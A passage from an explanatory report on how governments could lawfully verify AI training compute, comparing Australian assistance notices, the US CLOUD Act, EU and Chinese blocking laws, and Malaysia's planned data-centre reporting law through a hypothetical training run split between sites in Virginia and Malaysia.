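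Apple's reaction shows how a cloud provider might respond to a compute notice it disliked. It could stop offering confidential computing in Britain, which would leave honest customers less secure, while a developer with something to hide could rent machines elsewhere. Also, if the provider must keep secret that its measurements come from a compulsory system, the government can't easily show other countries how it checked a developer's figures.

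### Australian requests and notices

Australia passed its assistance law in December 2018, in the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act. It created three instruments.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Head of a police or intelligence agency | No | Help the company is willing to give, including new capabilities |
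| Technical assistance notice | Head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO or of a police or similar agency | Yes | Help the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | Building a new capability |

The law covers companies that provide an electronic service to even one user in Australia, and companies whose services support it. A cloud provider clearly qualifies, and a colocation landlord probably does if its tenants serve Australians. The help can include giving technical information, installing software or equipment and modifying a service. An Australian agency could therefore ask for something like the gateway device, but a notice would not replace any warrant it needed to read the traffic.

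Both compulsory notices must serve national security or the investigation of a serious offence, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The decision-maker must find the demand reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. This includes considering whether it is the least intrusive option for people who are not of interest to the agency.

Before issuing a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can then insist on an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge. No judge has to approve either kind of notice. In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, recommended moving approval to an independent tribunal. Parliament does not appear to have made this change.

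When the law passed, a company that disobeyed a compulsory notice faced a penalty of up to about A$10 million. Anyone who reveals a request or notice without authority can go to prison for five years, but companies may publish the total number they receive.

### The ban on systemic weaknesses

None of the three instruments can make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. Officials may ask for a weakness in technology connected with a particular target, but not if it is likely to put other people's information at risk. A capability notice also can't make a company build a new way to remove encryption, although British law can.

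Technology companies object that a weakness built for one target rarely affects only that target, because the tool that creates it also works on other people's devices. The government replies that the ban covers this danger. The definition leaves real doubt about how to distinguish a weakness limited to one target from one that endangers other people, and no published court decision appears to have settled the question.

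Measuring compute would raise the problem less often than reading messages, because software that reports accelerator-hours does not weaken anyone's encryption. But a chip's confidential mode can switch off its performance counters, and an order to turn them back on across the whole data centre would weaken protection for every customer who relies on that mode. An order covering only the developer's 16,000 accelerators might be lawful if the provider could keep the change from affecting other customers.

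Agencies have mostly relied on voluntary help. Law-enforcement agencies made seven requests between December 2018 and June 2019, and 11 in the following year. They issued no compulsory notices in either period. Later annual reports list dozens of requests a year, but these figures exclude the intelligence agencies. The low number of notices doesn't prove that companies would have helped without the law, since they may have agreed because they knew the agencies could compel them.

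### Whether these powers could serve compute verification

The table compares the AI Act with the strongest British and Australian instruments.

| | EU AI Act | British capability notice | Australian capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | European Commission | Secretary of State | Attorney-General |
| Purpose | Compliance with AI rules and investigation of systemic risks | Making warrants and data authorisations workable | Serious crime and national security |
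| Can it bind a cloud host? | No, except as a developer of its own models | Yes | Yes |
| Highest level of assistance | Fourth, through the developer | Fifth | Fifth, but without systemic weaknesses |
| Main safeguard | Right to be heard and review by the Court of Justice | Approval by a judicial commissioner | Consultation and, on request, an expert assessment |

The EU could lawfully use its powers to check compute today if it relied on evidence from the developer. It has a legal threshold to enforce and does not need to suspect a crime. It can fine a developer for lying, but it has no way to compare the developer's account with an independent one.

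Britain does not legally require developers to report large training runs, so there is no declaration to verify. If the security services suspected that the split run was part of a hostile state's weapons programme, they could seek warrants for billing records and utilisation readings from both cloud providers. A capability notice could require the providers to be able to supply this data. The intelligence agencies can also apply for bulk warrants for communications data without naming each customer. They would have to argue that accelerator-hours are communications data and that national security requires collecting every customer's. A commissioner might well ask why a simple reporting rule would not be enough.

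Australia's conditions are stricter for an ordinary false declaration. Police can use a notice only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and giving false information to a federal agency normally carries a maximum of 12 months. They could not use a notice against the developer for understating its compute unless they were also investigating something more serious, such as a major fraud. ASIO could act on a genuine threat to national security, but a notice covering customers whom nobody suspected would be hard to square with the duty to consider less intrusive options.

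## What if the operator or its machines are in another country?

A US court can order an operator to hand over records stored abroad if the court has jurisdiction over the operator and the operator controls the records. It can rarely compel a foreign operator that does no business in the US, and it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre. European and Chinese laws restrict what companies may give American officials, so an operator may have to break one country's law to obey another's.

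### Power over a company and power over a place

Suppose the first provider in the split training run has its 16,000 accelerators in Virginia and the second has its 16,000 in Malaysia. If an American company runs the Malaysian site, a US court can order its head office to produce the developer's bills and fine the company if it refuses. But American agents cannot enter the site, because a US warrant has no force in Malaysia.

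If a Singaporean company runs the Virginia site, agents with a warrant can enter, and a court can demand the records the company keeps there. Records held by a parent company in Singapore are harder to get. Some US courts ask whether the American business has a legal right to obtain such records, while others ask only whether it can get them in practice.

The US government has the least power when a Malaysian company runs the Malaysian site and does no business in the United States. In *Marc Rich & Co. v. United States* (1983), the Second Circuit let a grand jury demand records from a Swiss commodities trader, which faced a fine of $50,000 a day for refusing. But there were grounds to suspect that the trader had conspired with its American subsidiary to evade US taxes. A Malaysian operator that only rented out machines, without knowing what the developer had told an American agency, would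 have a much stronger objection to such a demand.

Regulators also need authority to serve their demands abroad. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not serve a subpoena by mail on the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain in France, because Congress had not authorised that method.

Prosecutors can instead ask Malaysia for help under the mutual legal assistance treaty the two countries have had since 2009, which commits each to collect evidence for the other's criminal cases. Such requests are slow. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that those sent to the United States took about ten months on average, three times as long as the training run. Prosecutors could also subpoena the developer for its copies of the Malaysian invoices, but those would not be independent evidence.

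### The Microsoft Ireland dispute

In December 2013, US federal agents obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in Dublin. The district court held the company in contempt. In 2016 the Second Circuit reversed, ruling that Congress had not intended warrants under the Stored Communications Act to apply to emails kept abroad.

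The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. The following month, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which changed the law to require a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, so the Court dismissed the old dispute as moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

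*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire 2020) explains that control replaced location as the deciding factor under the CLOUD Act. The Act did not change which providers are subject to US jurisdiction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication White Paper CLOUD Act*.

### Does the CLOUD Act cover compute-usage logs?

The Act probably covers compute records if the operator is a cloud provider that serves the public. It applies to communications and to "any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber". The 38.4 million accelerator-hours on the developer's Malaysian bill clearly pertain to a customer. So do utilisation readings, if the provider can match them to the developer's account. The site's total electricity use is less likely to qualify because it combines many customers' use, but prosecutors could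 seek it from an American operator with an ordinary subpoena.

The other limits of the stored-records law still apply, so a regulator could not use the CLOUD Act for routine checks, and the Act still does not cover colocation landlords. If the Malaysian site has never measured utilisation, prosecutors would have to ask for an All Writs order against its American owner, and a judge would probably hesitate to make the owner install software in another country.

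### How a provider can object

The CLOUD Act created a special motion for providers caught between two countries' laws. Morgan Lewis' *Government Requests for Data CLOUD Act Attempts to Provide Guidance* (2018) gives the deadline as 14 days after the provider receives the demand. The provider must reasonably believe two things:

1. The customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States.
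2. Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government", meaning one that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and offers providers a similar right to object.

The judge can then cancel or change the demand if disclosure would break the foreign law and the interests of justice require it.

The second provider could not use this motion because the developer is American and Malaysia does not appear to have a CLOUD Act agreement, although Britain and Australia do. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the motion also covers records, but the statute allows it only against demands for the contents of communications, so it would not cover demands for usage logs.

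The provider could still argue that the request is unusually voluminous or would cause an undue burden. It could also object on grounds of comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws and interests. Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act Creates New Framework for Cross Border Data Access* notes that the Act preserved the older case law on comity for countries without an agreement.

### Laws that forbid compliance

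Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still transfer the data if another part of the GDPR allows it. The article protects information about people, so it could cover the names and email addresses of the developer's engineers but not a company's total accelerator-hours.

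The EU's Data Act of 2023 fills much of that gap. Article 32 requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. If no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, proportionate and supported by reasons, and allows a court to review the provider's objection and consider the interests that European law protects. An American court order for one developer's logs might meet these conditions, but a demand for every customer's usage would be less likely to.

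China's rule is much broader. Article 36 of its Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations in China from giving foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies any data stored there unless Chinese authorities approve. Accelerator-hours, power readings and customer names would all count as data. In serious cases, an operator that disobeys can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can lose its business licence.

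The US stored-records law also acts as a blocking law, because it generally prevents American providers from giving foreign governments the contents of communications. It does not stop a provider from voluntarily giving a foreign government usage records, since its restriction on disclosure to a "governmental entity" covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States. The Virginia provider could therefore give Malaysia the developer's accelerator-hours if its contract allowed this, but not the developer's emails.

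### How US courts weigh the conflict

The main precedent is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a lawsuit over a light aircraft that crashed in Iowa. Its French makers argued that a French law made it a crime to give evidence to a foreign court except through official channels. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. It listed factors for judges to weigh:

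- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far disclosure or refusal would harm each country's important interests

If the second provider were an American company with its site in Germany instead of Malaysia, prosecutors would have the stronger argument on importance and specificity, because they would be asking for one customer's usage over 100 days. The provider could argue that the records originated in Germany and that German authorities might help. A judge would probably order disclosure anyway, since Germany has little interest in hiding how many machines an American company rented.

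Even a strong foreign objection may fail. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks said Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the mutual legal assistance treaty. The judges thought that a treaty request was unlikely to work and that the American interest in national security was stronger. The interest in investigating a false compute declaration would be weaker unless prosecutors could connect the declaration to a comparable danger.

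One of the banks had no American branch but still had to answer because it held an account at an American bank, and a statute lets the government demand foreign banks' records about such accounts. Congress has not passed a similar law for data centres that use American chips, though the export-control conditions described earlier can have a similar effect.

### Operators owned by foreign states

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states are generally immune from American lawsuits. The immunity extends to a company if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state's ownership of a parent company does not by itself extend the immunity to the parent's subsidiaries.

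But the Act makes an exception for commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States, and renting accelerators to an AI developer is a commercial activity. A site in Virginia would easily have that connection, and a site in Malaysia might have it if the operator signed its contract with the developer in California.

Criminal investigators can also cite *Türkiye Halk Bankası v. United States* (2023), a case about a Turkish state-owned bank. The Supreme Court held that the Act does not give immunity from criminal prosecution, but left open whether another rule might. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against an unnamed state-owned company that defied a grand jury subpoena. The company had claimed immunity and said that its own country's law prevented it from complying.

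Such a fine may be hard to collect, because the Act protects much state property from seizure. Courts also have much less power over a state that runs a data centre for its own military or scientific work, since that is not a commercial activity. A verifier would need that state's permission, probably through the kind of inspection treaty discussed earlier.

### European production orders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge or prosecutor in one EU country demand data directly from a provider based or represented in another. This replaces many requests between governments. According to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), the regulation covers communication services and many cloud hosts that serve EU customers, even if they have no servers or offices in Europe. A provider outside the EU is covered only if it aims its service at one or more EU countries or has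 a significant number of users there. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. A covered provider outside the EU must appoint a representative to receive orders.

The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate preservation order requires it to keep data, generally for 60 days. Loksa (2026) notes in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* that a provider can point out a conflict with another country's law but generally has no independent way to challenge the order. A provider that does not comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

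German prosecutors might use the regulation if they suspected the developer of defrauding German investors by lying about its training runs. If both providers served the EU, prosecutors could send orders to their European representatives. Accelerator-hours would arguably count as subscriber data, which includes the type and duration of a service and which prosecutors can request for any offence. Utilisation logs would more likely count as traffic data, which they can usually request only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Prosecutors could get records of both halves of the run within ten days, much sooner than through a treaty request.

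But Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation* explains that the orders are for criminal investigations and must be necessary and proportionate. The AI Office cannot use them to check a developer's documentation, because breaches of the AI Act's rules on models lead to administrative fines, not criminal trials. The orders also cover only data the provider already has.

### Malaysia's plan to collect the data itself

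A country that hosts data centres can require local operators to report. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government wanted to know who operated each data centre, where it was and how many GPUs it was bringing in. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a monitoring law as under consideration. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) later reported that Johari had said the requirements would become law and cover electricity use.

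Malaysia lacks much of this information. It has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025 but does not require a licence to import them. Data centres also do not have to reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies buying Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

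The digital ministry expects to introduce a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill in 2027, but the government does not appear to have published it, and the ministry has not said which of Johari's requirements it will contain. Johari has also narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls, so a verifier trying to account for all the computing at a site would miss any Chinese-made accelerators.

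Power readings would not show which chips a site contains or how many. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, and that cooling and other equipment also use power. Even if all 16 megawatts went to chips running at their rated power, the site could contain about 22,900 H100s or 16,000 B200s, and the B200s could do considerably more computing. Tom's Hardware argues that reliable checks would need physical audits or a way to track individual chips. Johari has not said whether officials will inspect sites or collect serial numbers.

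Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament approved on 7 October, requires data centres with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment to have a licence. Larger data centres and major cloud providers need a second licence for security and resilience. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* reports that the maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The law is meant to prevent outages and save energy, but adding a compute-reporting duty to an existing licence would be easier for Singapore than building a new system.

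### One operator in Virginia and one in Malaysia

The table shows how each government could get evidence about the split run, assuming that American prosecutors are investigating the developer's false declaration and that Malaysia has passed a law like the one Johari described.

| Evidence | US government | Malaysian government |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours in Virginia | Court order to the provider | Voluntary disclosure or a treaty request |
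| Accelerator-hours in Malaysia, American operator | Court order under the CLOUD Act | Domestic order, if it has a criminal case or a US request |
| Accelerator-hours in Malaysia, Malaysian operator with no US business | Treaty request, or the developer's own invoices | Domestic order, if it has a criminal case or a US request |
| Number of US-controlled chips at the Malaysian site | Exporters' records or a request to Malaysia | Report under the new law |
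| Electricity use at the Malaysian site | Request to Malaysia, or a subpoena to an American operator | Report under the new law |
| Inspection of the Virginia site | Warrant | Only with US permission |
| Inspection of the Malaysian site | Only with Malaysian permission | Domestic search powers |

If an American company runs the Malaysian site, US prosecutors can collect both sets of bills and add up all 76.8 million accelerator-hours. If a Malaysian company runs it, the prosecutors may have proof of only the Virginia half, about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the developer declared.

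Malaysia's reports would show that the second site had 16,000 controlled accelerators, which could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at full speed, but not how much of that capacity the developer used. Malaysia could ask the operator for the bills, but its police probably could not open their own case, because lying to an American agency is unlikely to be a crime in Malaysia. They might still act on a US request, though Malaysia can refuse to help if the same conduct would not be a crime under its own law.

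Johari has offered to tell American officials which data centres house particular chips. That would help them find the second site, but voluntary cooperation is unreliable. Singapore said in November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including the cloud company Megaspeed.

Without an agreement, neither government could routinely add up the two providers' figures before anyone suspected a crime, or monitor both sites during the run. A CLOUD Act agreement would not solve this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that such agreements let foreign governments seek data directly from American providers in cases of serious crime, as long as they do not target US persons, so Malaysia could not use one to check an American developer.

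The two governments would need an agreement written for compute reporting. It would have to set a common method of counting FLOP and a common way to identify customers, so that the governments could recognise the developer's accounts in both countries. They would also have to exchange figures often enough to notice a run within 100 days and agree who else could see those figures. Malaysia would probably also have to override the confidentiality clauses in many operators' contracts.
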